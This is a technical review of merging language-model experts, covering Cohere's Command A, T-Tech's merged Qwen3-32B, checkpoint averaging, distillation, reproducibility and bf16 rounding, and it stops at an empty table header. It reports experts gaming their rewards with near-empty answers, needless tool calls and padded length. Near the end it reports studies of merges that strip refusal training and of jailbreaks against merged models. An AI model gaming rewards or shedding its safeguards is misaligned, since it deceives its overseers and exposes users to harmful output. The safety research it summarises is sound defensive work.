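Command A is a linear merge with unequal weights, which Cohere's staff searched for manually. When a candidate merge did badly in one domain, they raised the weight of that domain's expert. They also tried small changes to every weight of the best candidate so far.

Raising an expert's weight usually improved performance in its own domain, but the effect on the other domains was much harder to predict. Some loss there is built into the method because the weights sum to 1. If six experts have equal weights and one rises to 0.25, the other five must fall from 0.167 to 0.15. Their domains then get less of their own expert's update and more from the expert whose weight rose.

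Cohere also tried task vectors and spherical interpolation (defined below) and found no significant improvement to justify the extra complexity. It gives no scores for these trials and does not say whether any used a total scale above 1, so the result does not contradict the controlled experiments, in which a larger total scale often helped greatly. Command A's size may also have mattered, since the choice of method made little difference for the largest PaLM-2 models.

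Merging takes little compute, but Cohere had to test every candidate, which was the bottleneck. About 500 separate metrics informed the final model. Trying one increase and one decrease for each of six weights produces 12 candidates, and scoring them all on 500 metrics produces 6,000 results. Many of the differences would be noise, because even if two candidates were equally good, about 25 of the 500 metrics would differ significantly at the usual 5% level by chance.

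### Compatible experts before strong experts

Researchers usually take the experts as given and look for the best formula for merging them. At Cohere, much of the work went into changing how the teams trained the experts. The company concluded that consistency between experts matters more than how good each one is alone.

Cohere included merges that left out one expert at a time to find experts that damaged others, which it calls collisions. The main remedy was to add a small amount of data from the other domains to each expert's training, which Cohere regards as a regulariser that keeps the experts compatible. This fits the earlier toy cases, in which averaging preserved a change that all the experts made and shrank a change that only one made. The shared examples must also have the same style and formatting in every expert's training data, because small differences caused collisions too.

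Some experts use special tokens, such as those that mark a tool call. Other experts never see these tokens in training, so their embeddings for them (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens) stay untrained. Cohere first tried taking each embedding only from the experts that had trained it, which helped. Training the embeddings in the shared starting checkpoint and then merging them like any other parameter worked much better, even though the resulting embeddings were probably of lower quality.

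The mathematics team found that its strongest candidates sometimes made the full merge worse, so it chose which candidates to put forward based on smaller trial merges of reasoning and instruction-following experts. The finding agrees with the experiments on training length, in which the expert checkpoint that performed best on its own was often not the best one to merge.

### Why a company would organise training this way

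Cohere's main reason for merging is organisational. Code and mathematics have plenty of synthetic training data, because a program can check the answers, while safety and retrieval rely more on human annotators. Combining such different datasets in one training run would require one schedule that suits them all. Training separate experts lets each team choose its own data, algorithm and settings, and work without waiting for the others. Cohere can then adjust the balance between skills by changing the merging weights, with no further training. Cohere also says that using 500 metrics would have been far less practical in a more centralised organisation.

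The teams still have to coordinate. They must start from the same checkpoint, include one another's data in their training and keep their formatting consistent, and a team may have to give up its best model for the sake of the merge.

The merged model also needed more training before release. In the final polishing stage, Cohere generated four responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences), and trained the merged model on the highest-scoring one. Cohere then alternated between training on stored comparisons and training on newly generated responses until human ratings stopped improving. This stage produced the largest gains in responding both safely and helpfully.

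The finished model was competitive for its time. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 80.0, compared with 77.0 for Llama 3.3 70B and 68.5 for GPT-4o. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, it scored 50.8, behind DeepSeek V3 at 59.1. A successful commercial model with more than 100 billion parameters can therefore be built using two rounds of linear merging. But these scores were measured after polishing, so they do not isolate the effect of merging. We also cannot tell from them how good the model would have been if Cohere had put the same data, staff and compute into joint training.

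### A corporate model merged from three experts

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison with joint training for a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, which the Russian company T-Tech adapted for more than 200 internal applications. T-Tech first trained the model on examples from every domain together, then used reinforcement learning to make three experts from the result: general dialogue, instruction following, and function calling (choosing a software tool and filling in its inputs). The merged model now handles 116 million requests a month, half of the traffic on the company's platform.

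T-Tech merged the experts by spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, which follows an arc between two models instead of a straight line. If Ω is the angle between their parameter lists, θ_A and θ_B, the merged model is

[sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θ_A + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ_B,

where t runs from 0 at A to 1 at B. If the two lists are at right angles, the halfway point gives each a coefficient of 0.707, so it is as long as the originals, whereas a plain average would be 29% shorter. If the angle is only 0.1 radians, or about six degrees, both coefficients are 0.5006, and SLERP is almost the same as averaging. Experts from one starting checkpoint usually differ by a small angle, which may be why Cohere saw no benefit from SLERP. T-Tech's experts probably differed by very little, since each trained for at most 200 steps with a learning rate of one millionth.

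The next table compares the merged model with its starting checkpoint, the expert in each skill, and two models that T-Tech trained jointly on all three rewards. The second joint model started from the general expert and had 1.7 times the training budget of the first.

| Test | Start | Matching expert | Merge | Recovery | Joint | Joint, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General dialogue, Russian | 92.5 | 95.3 | 93.9 | 51% | 94.0 | 94.7 |
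| The company's own tasks | 66.0 | 70.7 | 69.6 | 75% | 70.3 | 70.5 |
| Following instructions, Russian | 78.7 | 82.7 | 79.9 | 30% | 77.0 | 78.6 |
| Function calling, English | 68.6 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 101% | 70.4 | 72.1 |
| Function calling, Russian | 58.2 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 91% | 60.9 | 65.3 |

The merge kept nearly all of the function-calling expert's gain but less than a third of the gain in following instructions. Joint training from the same starting checkpoint did slightly better on dialogue and company tasks but made instruction following worse than it was at the start. With the larger budget, joint training nearly matched the merge on function calling and beat it on both measures of general quality. Tsymboi and colleagues chose merging because joint training needed a careful search for the right mixture of domains, which they would have to repeat for each new skill. Their comparison does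 not show that merging saves compute, because it is unclear how the joint runs' budgets relate to the total of about 4,160 GPU-hours for the three experts.

Training the experts separately also made faults easier to repair. Each expert exploited a different loophole in its reward. The instruction-following expert learned to give nearly empty answers that met the formal requirements. When told to make the first letters of the lines spell "EXAMPLE", it wrote only those letters. T-Tech fixed this by penalising low-quality answers. The function-calling expert called tools when none was suitable, which T-Tech fixed by adding examples in which no tool applied. The general expert wrote longer and longer responses, which T-Tech fixed by penalising length.

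T-Tech also strengthened a penalty that keeps the general expert's predictions close to those of its starting checkpoint. Without it, the expert became worse in the other experts' domains and harmed the merge. Cohere shared data between experts to address the same concern about compatibility.

T-Tech first merged the instruction-following and function-calling experts, then merged the result with the general expert. This order scored highest on all five tests. On Russian function calling, it reached 65.7, compared with 61.3 and 64.4 for the other two orders. Tsymboi and colleagues attribute the effect to SLERP, whose result depends on the order of merging. However, they used the same coefficients for every order, and even a linear merge would then depend on the order. For example, if the first merge is half-and-half and its result has a weight of 0.8 in the second, the three experts have final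 weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the order determines which expert gets 0.2. They therefore varied the experts' relative weights as well as the order.

The two-stage merge also beat TIES and a version of SLERP that combined all three experts at once. It scored 69.6 on company tasks, compared with 63.8 for TIES and 64.4 for SLERP. But its first stage had separate coefficients for different parts of each layer, which gave the search more freedom, and the comparison did not include a plain linear average.

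T-Tech's experience differed from Cohere's in two other ways. At the supervised stage, one model trained on all the data was about as good as separate models for each domain, so merging offered no gain. T-Tech also left out an extra round of training after the merge, intended to restore consistent formatting, because it slightly reduced scores on instruction following and function calling. A company may need only one of Cohere's two merges, and may not need to train the model further afterward.

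### An equal-weight merge for Thai and finance

Equal-weight averages are less common in these reports. In *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), researchers at KBTG, the technology arm of a Thai banking group, describe two. The first combines Qwen3-8B, a general instruction-following model, with ThaiLLM-8B, which was further pre-trained on 63 billion tokens of Thai text. The second adds a finance model. The researchers merged existing models because training one model in every skill was too expensive, and because merging needs no GPU.

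The three models do not share one immediate starting checkpoint. The first two come from the raw Qwen3-8B-Base, but the finance model comes from Qwen3-8B itself and so already contains the instruction-following update. Writing τ_Q, τ_T and τ_F for the instruction-following, Thai and finance updates, the equal-weight average is

base + ⅔τ_Q + ⅓τ_T + ⅓τ_F.

Weighting the models equally therefore gives instruction following twice the coefficient of either speciality. The doubling comes from the models' ancestry rather than the chosen weights, but it may help in practice because the merged model has to answer questions in the expected form.

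The scores below are percentages of correct answers, with the models allowed to reason before answering.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Two-model average | Three-model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai school exams, age about 15 | 70.6 | 72.0 | 77.9 |
| Thai school exams, age about 18 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| Financial analyst exam | 80.6 | 82.0 | 85.2 |
| Thai investment consultant exam | 60.0 | 72.0 | 84.0 |

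Both averages beat Qwen3-8B on every test. The largest gain, from 60% to 84% on the consultant exam, is the least certain because the exam has only 25 questions, so the gain amounts to six more correct answers. The 4.6-point gain on the financial analyst exam is firmer evidence because that exam has 1,032 questions. The comparison leaves out the finance model's own scores, so it doesn't show how much of that model's performance the merge kept. The finance model might do better than the merge on finance, or the merge might have gained something from the Thai update that neither of the other models had.

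### Averaging checkpoints before release

Two other release reports cover averages of checkpoints from one training run. Even in this easier case, the results differ.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 averages of late pre-training checkpoints of Soofi S, a model with about 30 billion parameters. The best was an equal-weight average of 13 checkpoints. Compared with the single checkpoint the team had already chosen, it raised accuracy on German tests from 80.10% to 80.34% but lowered accuracy on English tests from 77.39% to 77.28%. The team kept the single checkpoint because they judged that the averages were not clearly better.

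Droste and colleagues ranked the candidates on four scores, two for each language, and summarized the results by mean rank. The average had the best mean rank, 3.00, compared with 9.25 for the chosen checkpoint. But the differences in scores were tiny, and ranks don't reflect their size. Picking the best of 22 candidates on the same tests would also exaggerate the average's small advantage.

SK Telecom reached the opposite conclusion for A.X K2, a mixture-of-experts model with 688 billion parameters. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the company averaged the last six pre-training checkpoints, giving later ones more weight, and the result was consistently stronger than any single checkpoint. The report does not give scores to support this. The six checkpoints covered only about 8 billion tokens of training, so they were close together and averaging them carried little risk.

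The Soofi S team is unusual in publishing a full set of merges it decided not to use. A company that tries merging and abandons it has little reason to describe the attempt in a report about a different model. Release reports therefore probably overstate how often merging succeeds and cannot be used to estimate its failure rate.

### The turn to distillation

Tsymboi and colleagues call merging a standard step in training large models, but the examples they cite, Llama 3, Aya Expanse and Command A, date from 2024 and 2025. Many of the 2026 reports describe multi-teacher distillation instead. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* gives the most direct reason for avoiding merges, which is that improving a model in one domain often makes it worse in another. It calls this a "see-saw effect" and argues that it happens because combining parameters can disrupt structures that an expert depends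 on. It makes the same criticism of fine-tuning on one domain after another.

Cohere observed something similar when it changed the weights it gave its experts, so the two companies differ mainly in their remedies. Cohere made the experts more alike and searched for a good balance, while the KAT-Coder team used on-policy distillation. The student still uses a single set of parameters for all domains, so the domains can still interfere with each other, but training can produce parameter changes that no weighted sum of the experts could produce.

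Other developers emphasise results or convenience. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), a distilled student matched or beat the best of its expert teachers in most domains, on tests that included competition mathematics and code. By default, the student learns both from imitating these teachers and from rewards for correct answers, which gives it a way to improve on them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that distillation lets developers train and evaluate each expert independently before combining them. Cohere gives the same reason for merging, so letting teams work in parallel is not a reason to choose one method over the other.

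DeepSeek-V4 has the most teachers of these models, more than ten according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). The survey also lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and the earlier KAT-Coder-V2 as models that combine specialists by distillation. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 do the same, as Xie and colleagues noted. *Motif 3* (2026) and *Micius-Flash* (2026) describe two more, whose students had already received broad supervised training.

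These developers differ in how closely the student has to match the experts. A common measure of the mismatch at one token is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

sum over all tokens v of p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)),

where p is the student's probability and q is the expert's. It is large when the student favours tokens that the expert considers unlikely. Calculating it exactly requires the expert's probability for every token in the vocabulary, which may have more than 100,000 entries. A cheaper method looks only at the token y that the student actually produced and uses log p(y) − log q(y). Averaged over many samples, this gives the same value, but each estimate is noisier.

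| Model | Experts | What the student matches at each token |
|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 2 | The expert's probabilities for all tokens |
| *Micius-Flash* | 4 | The expert's 32 most likely tokens, with the rest as one group |
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* | 5 | The expert's probabilities for all tokens |
| *Motif 3* | 7 | The expert's probability for the token the student produced |
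| DeepSeek-V4 | More than 10 | The expert's probabilities for all tokens |

On-policy distillation can become unstable in long tasks. The KAT-Coder team found that as a student's response grows, it may become unlike anything the expert saw in training, which makes the expert's probabilities less reliable. The team therefore gave some tokens less weight.

Tuned merges recovered most of what distillation did in Xie and colleagues' controlled comparison, so the popularity of distillation is not evidence that merging fails. Laboratories with large training budgets may accept the expense of distillation for a small or more dependable improvement. Merging is also easier to adjust afterwards. Cohere could rebalance Command A's skills by changing six numbers, while a distilled model would need more training.

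Distillation can combine models of different sizes, which a weighted sum cannot do. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that reads text from images. Its developers trained teachers with 4 billion parameters and distilled them into a student with 0.8 billion, which itself started from a merged model. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) also describes combining distillation with merging. Its developers distil several specialists in images and text into one model, and they class their calibration step with methods that fit merging coefficients to unlabelled data.

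## Reproducing a merged model

Anyone with the expert files and the merging coefficients can recompute a merged model in minutes. Without them, reproducing the model means training every expert again on its own data and rerunning the search that picked the coefficients. Training T-Tech's three experts alone took about 4,160 GPU-hours.

Outsiders can check a linear merge because its arithmetic has an exact answer. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) describes such a check for a single fine-tuned model. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter for a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model and added its update to the original weights. They then recomputed every changed weight from the original model and the adapter, and confirmed that all other weights matched Nvidia's release byte for byte. The same check would work for any linear merge whose developer published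 the experts.

Retraining the experts won't reproduce a merged model exactly, because each training run gives a slightly different expert. A second team can at best get results within the normal variation between runs, which merging papers often don't measure. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) merges eight experts, each trained once. It acknowledges that a variation of a point or two could erase its 0.98-point lead over a stronger method, though not its 11.88-point lead over TIES.

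### What a complete record contains

Many public merges come from mergekit, an open-source program that reads a short configuration file and writes the merged model. The table lists what a second team would need to reproduce a merge, and compares it with the main fields of that file and the settings Cai and colleagues published for their merges.

| Item | mergekit configuration file | Cai and colleagues |
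|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Yes, if the method uses one | Yes |
| Expert files | Names only | Release promised |
| Coefficients and other settings | Yes | Yes, but no random seeds for the Llama merges |
| Order of merging | One step per recipe | Yes |
| Number format of the merged weights | Yes | No |
| Treatment of special-token embeddings | Source of the tokenizer | For some methods |
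| Software version | No | No |
| Every candidate tried, with its score | No | Number of candidates, and scores for a few |

DARE and DELLA drop entries at random, so two people who use the same settings but different random seeds get different models. An expert's name doesn't reliably identify it, because its owner can replace the files under that name. A checksum of each file would show which version went into the merge.

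Coefficients can be ambiguous unless the record also identifies the software. Hitit and colleagues print a task arithmetic formula that adds the task vectors, and they give every coefficient as 1. Their merges were actually equal-weight averages, as the released code makes clear. Someone who followed the printed formula for 12 models would get a total scale of 12 instead of 1, and probably a broken model.

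Small public merges often come with little documentation beyond the recipe. mergekit writes a README for each merge with basic information for a model card. mergekit-community's *mergekit-slerp-eundxnq*, a 16-gigabyte model on Hugging Face, has a 1.13-kilobyte README and a 433-byte configuration file. For Tokerss's *merge2*, the two files are 1.05 kilobytes and 336 bytes. Files this short can hold a recipe but little information about rejected candidates.

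Many models come without even a bare recipe. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face documented no parent. It also points to two merges, NeuralPipe-7B-slerp and Monarch-7B, whose creators published the exact mergekit configuration. With the same expert files and software, another person could rebuild these models but could not tell how their creators chose the weights. The same information is missing for the much larger Command A, because Cohere did not disclose the candidates in its search.

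### Why order matters

Averaging A with B and then averaging the result with C gives

½(½A + ½B) + ½C = ¼A + ¼B + ½C.

If experts are merged one at a time with a 50/50 average at each step, the last expert gets half the weight, and each earlier expert's share halves whenever another is added. To end with equal weights, the kth expert needs a weight of 1/k when it is added, and the existing merge needs (k − 1)/k. The order then makes no difference, apart from rounding.

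Cai and colleagues merged their five Qwen3-4B experts one at a time, using the half-and-half rule. The table shows the score on one benchmark for each skill after every step, with the coefficients listed in the order they added the experts.

| Latest expert | Coefficients | Mathematics | Code | Science | Instructions | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1 | 16.7 | 14.2 | 20.2 | 86.0 | 29.8 |
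| Mathematics | 1/2, 1/2 | 42.3 | 20.8 | 41.4 | 69.7 | 29.8 |
| Science | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 49.6 | 66.9 | 29.7 |
| Code | 1/8, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | 53.3 | 42.1 | 41.0 | 62.4 | 29.8 |
| Tool use | 1/16, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | 25.8 | 26.7 | 48.5 | 59.4 | 30.0 |
| All five at once | 1/5 each | 45.4 | 27.8 | 51.3 | 62.9 | 33.8 |

The sequential merge ended with a mean normalised score of 0.583, which is 12.1% below the equal-weight average's 0.663. Its score was 0.744 before the tool-use expert was added. The mathematics score kept rising as the mathematics expert's coefficient fell from 1/2 to 1/8, probably because the science and code experts were also fairly good at mathematics, scoring 47.5 and 46.5 on the same test. The tool-use expert scored only 17.1 on that test, and giving it half the weight halved the merge's mathematics score. The equal-weight average also did slightly better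 on tool use, despite giving the tool-use expert a smaller coefficient.

The 12.1% loss is for this merge order only. Five experts can produce 60 different merges under the half-and-half rule, because the first two always get equal coefficients and swapping them changes nothing. Cai and colleagues tested one of the 60. If the tool-use expert had come first, its coefficient would have been 1/16.

Merge order has a further effect on methods that edit the task vectors, because each step edits the result of the previous one. Sequential DELLA finished 11.8% below its joint version, and sequential TIES finished 21.6% below. But sequential TIES kept more tool-use skill, scoring 50.7 compared with 30.0 for the joint merge.

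Merge order should not affect task arithmetic. The sequential and joint merges both add 0.3 of every task vector to the starting checkpoint, yet their mean normalised scores were 0.884 and 0.908 respectively. On the science test, they scored 45.1% and 51.4%. That test has 198 questions with four sampled answers each, so sampling alone gives the difference a standard error of at most 2.5 points. The gap might come from chance, rounding between steps or an unrecorded difference in set-up. The 0.024 difference in mean score is larger than the gap between joint task arithmetic and either DARE or Localize-and-Stitch in the same study, so rankings based on such small gaps may change if the study is repeated.

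### How selection inflates a score

A developer who tests many merges and reports the best score will usually overstate that merge's performance. Suppose 50 merges are equally good and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of one point. The highest of the 50 scores will be about 2.2 points too high on average. A second team that rebuilds the winning merge exactly and tests it on new questions should expect a score about 2.2 points lower.

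| Equally good merges tested | Average inflation of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 200 | 2.75 |

Real candidates differ in quality, which makes part of the winner's lead genuine. If the true scores have a standard deviation s and the errors a standard deviation e, both normally distributed, the inflation is

m × e² / √(s² + e²),

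where m is the number in the table. With s and e both equal to one point, the best of 50 merges looks 3.2 points better than the average merge, and half of that lead is luck. Testing every candidate on the same questions also helps. A question that is unusually easy raises all the scores together, so only the errors that differ between candidates can affect the choice.

Scoring the winning merge on a separate test set removes the inflation. Repeating the evaluation on the same questions does not remove it completely, since the winner may simply suit those questions. Horoi and colleagues reserved a tenth of their image training data for tuning the merges, then scored the chosen merges on separate test data. Cai and colleagues reused the search questions for their final scores, so those scores may still be inflated.

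### Unequal search effort

Selection also distorts comparisons between methods. By the table above, luck alone gives a method with 30 candidates an advantage of half a standard error over an equally good method with ten. The method with 30 also has more chances to find settings that are actually better. Cai and colleagues' searches ranged from 30 candidates for TIES, DARE and DELLA to none for averaging. *M-Loss* (2026), which compares merges of image classifiers, likewise tuned every method except simple averaging. Task arithmetic with a tuned coefficient is a fairer baseline, provided it gets as many candidates as the method it is compared with.

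How much a grid search helps also depends on the models. In *STAR* (2025), it barely improved TIES on Flan-T5-base but clearly helped on Flan-T5-large, especially when many models were merged. A comparison with untuned TIES could therefore be misleading for the larger model even if it is reasonable for the smaller one.

Two papers can use the same name for very different merges. Hitit and colleagues fixed the TIES scale at 0.1 and kept the largest 10% of each task vector's entries. Cai and colleagues' search selected scales of 0.9 to 1.0 and kept the largest 20%. Hitit and colleagues' smaller updates left their TIES merges close to the starting checkpoints, so their finding that TIES gains little does not contradict the much larger changes that Cai and colleagues measured.

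Sometimes the cause of a disagreement is visible only in the code. When Xie and colleagues inspected the code for a published comparison of distillation methods, they found that the method trained on recorded responses used the same learning rate as the method it was compared with, and was also trained to predict the prompts. Their own code was still under legal review when their paper appeared.

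### Does 16-bit rounding matter?

Developers usually store models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. According to *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), the nearest bfloat16 values above and below a weight w are between |w|/256 and |w|/128 away. Rounding to the nearest value therefore removes every change smaller than 0.2% of the weight, and for some weights it removes changes of up to 0.4%. A 1% change survives, but its size is rounded.

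Averaging brings more changes below this threshold. The next value the format can store above 1 is 1.0078. If one of five experts raises a weight from 1 by that one step and the others leave it at 1, the equal-weight average is 1.0016, which rounds back to 1. Adding the task vectors with coefficients of 1 instead gives 1.0078, which the format stores exactly. Rounding can also enlarge a change. If the expert had raised the weight by three steps, the average would be 0.6 of a step above 1 and would round up to a full step.

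Experts trained by reinforcement learning are the most vulnerable to rounding error, because their weights move so little. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that 68.3% of the weights in one 14-billion-parameter model were unchanged in bfloat16 after such training, and that training on example responses changes many more. In *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning moved the weights of two 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 experts by about one rounding step. The paper merges the experts with the RegMean formula, using inputs from their own answers. After rounding to bfloat16, the merged update had a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the unrounded update, which means its component perpendicular to the unrounded update was about 29% as long as its component along it. Rounding barely affected the plain sum of the two task vectors, as the example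 above would suggest. Yang and colleagues therefore stored their merged models in 32 bits.

These figures describe the weights, and the effect on benchmark scores is less certain. One of the experts scored 43.3% on a mathematics competition in bfloat16 but 39.2% in float16, another 16-bit format. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 10.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so the drop may be due to chance. Even so, a change of format could hide or imitate the effect of a merge.

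Sandha and colleagues report a case where rounding probably did matter. Their adapter's median change was only 1.5% of a rounding step. Adding the adapter to the bfloat16 weights preserved 34% of the update's length, and the surviving changes had a cosine similarity of 0.26 with the intended update. An ordinary adapter with the same loss scored 63.5% on a test of terminal use, almost the same as the original model's 63.3%. An adapter that took the rounding into account during training scored 69.1%. The comparison does not include the ordinary adapter's score before rounding, so we can't tell exactly how much rounding lowered it. The updates were also deliberately small. In the same training run, the preserved share rose from 7% after five steps to 38% at the end, so experts trained for longer should lose less.

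Rounding the task vector separately does much less damage than rounding the whole model. In *Task Vector Quantization for Memory-Efficient Model Merging*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) stored the task vectors of image models in three or four bits per entry and still got good merges. The merges were much worse when they stored the complete experts in four bits. The entries of a task vector span a range about a tenth as wide as that of the weights, so the same number of bits gives much finer steps. A team that wants others to reproduce its merge could publish the starting checkpoint and compact task vectors instead of several full models.

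The record should also identify which copy of each expert was merged. During training, an optimiser may update a 32-bit copy while a 16-bit copy generates the responses. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) found that only 0.4% to 0.5% of the 16-bit weights in a 1.7-billion-parameter model changed at each step. The two copies can therefore have different task vectors.

Precision affects measurements too. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compared two programs for computing attention. They agreed almost perfectly in 32-bit arithmetic, but in bfloat16, switching between them changed the model's top-ranked token on 8.0% of prompts. The same model file can therefore give different answers after a software update. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) found that when one measure of interference in merged models was computed in bfloat16, 75%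 to 90% of its value was rounding error.

### Recovering the recipe from the weights

If a developer doesn't publish the recipe for a merge, it may still be possible to recover it from the released parameters. Bin Adil and Aamir's program samples parameters at the same positions in every model, reading 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of the full 15 gigabytes. A linear merge combines the experts position by position, so the merged model's samples are a weighted sum of the experts' samples, with the same weights as the full merge.

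Fitting the weights directly fails, because models with a shared ancestor are nearly identical and many different mixtures fit almost equally well. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore require the weights to sum to 1, then subtract the starting checkpoint from everything:

merged − start ≈ c₁(expert 1 − start) + … + c_N(expert N − start).

The differences between the experts and their starting checkpoint are the task vectors, which are usually almost at right angles, so each coefficient affects the fit differently. The starting checkpoint gets the remaining weight, so the method can recover the total scale of the coefficients as well as their ratio.

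Estimating the merge weights works well on the two merges with published recipes. For Monarch-7B, which merges three models using DARE and TIES, the estimated weights were 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, compared with published weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. NeuralPipe-7B-slerp combines two models in proportions that vary by layer. The estimates for its attention layers had a correlation of 0.999 with the published values, and the largest error was 0.048.

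The method is less reliable when two experts are similar. Suppose their task vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). An equal-weight average has the task vector (1, 0.005), but an error of 0.002 in the second entry would change the second expert's estimated weight from 0.5 to 0.7. Two of Monarch's parents had task vectors with a correlation of 0.987. The estimated weights were still correct, but the program did not certify the model as a merge, partly because DARE's random dropping leaves large errors in the fit.

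The investigator also has to supply the right candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B, and the program gave Monarch-7B a weight of 1.000 when it was on the list. When the list contained only more distant ancestors, the program gave one of them a weight of 0.44, which reflects shared ancestry rather than any step in making the model. Separate tests on 13 models with well-documented parents identified the right parent every time, but each search had only eight candidates.

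Other methods can identify parents without estimating the weights. *REEF* (2024) compares models' internal activations on the same text, and it identified all three parents of EvoLLM-JP-7B, a Japanese mathematics model made by merging. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) averaged pairs of image models and then fine-tuned the averages. It still found both parents of every merge, though there were only three candidates.

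Once the coefficients of a linear merge are recovered, the original order of the merging steps isn't needed, because any sequence that ends with coefficients of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 gives the same model apart from rounding. The search that led to those coefficients can't be recovered from the parameters. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also reorder its internal units, which defeats direct comparison of the parameters. These comparisons can't detect distillation either, because the student never contains a weighted copy of its teachers' parameters.

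## Tracing a fault in a merged model

The parameters of a merged model don't show which expert they came from, so developers can't trace a fault by reading them. But if they kept the experts, they can run each one separately and build new merges with different coefficients. These experiments can show whether the fault comes from one expert, from a coefficient so small that it diluted a skill, or from interference between experts, which doesn't appear in any expert alone.

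### A test for each origin

To check for an inherited fault, developers run each expert and the starting checkpoint on the prompts that the merge fails. If one of them fails in the same way, the merge probably inherited the fault from it. Good prompts for this check are questions that an expert answers correctly and the merge does not. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) measures the share of an expert's correct answers that the merge also gets right. This can reveal losses that a benchmark score doesn't show. If an expert and a merge each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, they may have as few as 40 correct answers in common.

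A diluted skill works in its expert but needs more of the expert's update than the merge applies, so raising that expert's coefficient should bring the skill back. The other coefficients have to stay fixed during the test, even if the total then exceeds 1. Lowering them to keep the total at 1 would shrink the other experts' updates, and an improvement could then come from that instead of the higher coefficient.

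To check for interference, developers leave out one expert at a time, as Cohere did. If mathematics performance recovers when they remove the code expert, the code update was probably interfering with it. But removing one of six equally weighted experts and averaging the rest also raises each remaining coefficient from 1/6 to 1/5, which could by itself restore a skill that averaging had weakened. Developers can rule out this explanation by keeping the coefficients at 1/6 and giving the missing weight to the starting checkpoint.

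A fault can have several origins at once. Moayedikia expands the curvature term of the interference bound into three parts. If u is the sum of the other experts' scaled task vectors, then

Ω_k = (c_k − 1)²τ_kᵀH_kτ_k + 2(c_k − 1)τ_kᵀH_k u + uᵀH_k u.

The (c_k − 1)² term measures dilution and the uᵀH_k u term measures interference. The remaining term is negative when the other updates point in the same direction as the expert's own, offsetting some of the loss from dilution. In the earlier toy case with separate tasks, dilution causes all of the average's extra loss of 0.25. When each task is also sensitive to the other expert's update, interference adds another 0.25. For a language model, the curvature H_k is too large to compute, so developers must rely on test merges.

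### How merges lose refusals

After pre-training, developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, and a merge can undo this training. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 120 merges from three instruction-tuned models. Half added a mathematics expert, and the other half added a public model that had lost its refusal training. The table shows the share of 400 harmful requests that each model complied with. A response counted as compliance only if two automated judges both rated it harmful.

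| Starting checkpoint | Before merging | With mathematics expert | With expert that lacks refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20% | down to 9% | up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17% | down to 7% | up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 48% | 51–65% (both experts) | 51–65% (both experts) |

On Qwen and Llama, compliance rose steadily with the coefficient of the expert that lacked refusals, as expected if the merged model inherits the fault from that expert. The four merging formulas agreed to within 3.5 percentage points, so the choice of expert mattered far more than the formula. The apparent benefit of the mathematics expert came mostly from judging errors, largely on requests for copyrighted text. On Mistral, which refused only about half of the requests to begin with, even the mathematics expert made the model less safe.

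Fixed test questions can also miss a fault. The Qwen and Llama merges with the mathematics expert looked about equally safe on these questions, but attempts to get around their refusals succeeded much more often with the Qwen merges. The unmerged Qwen model had the same weakness, so the weakness came from the starting checkpoint. Someone may also have deliberately corrupted a public expert before releasing it, a threat that other researchers study separately.

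To repair inherited faults, *When Skills Meet Safety* proposes removing part of an expert's update before merging. The method finds the directions in parameter space that matter for refusing by comparing the starting checkpoint with a version that doesn't refuse, then deletes the expert's changes along those directions. It can't repair damage outside these directions or a starting checkpoint that was already fragile.

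Refusals can also disappear through dilution. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blends instruction-tuned models with their raw pre-trained versions, which lack safety training. As the raw model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic text fell towards the raw model's level. When the starting checkpoint is the safer model, blending it back in can restore refusals, as it restored the long-document skill of Cohere's experts. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) recovers some lost safety this way without new safety data.

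The same merge can affect two safety skills very differently. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two experts from a one-billion-parameter model. One grades how harmful a medical prompt is on a four-level scale, and the other refuses harmful requests, including disguised ones.

| Model | Correct harm grades | Disguised harmful requests refused |
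|---|---|---|
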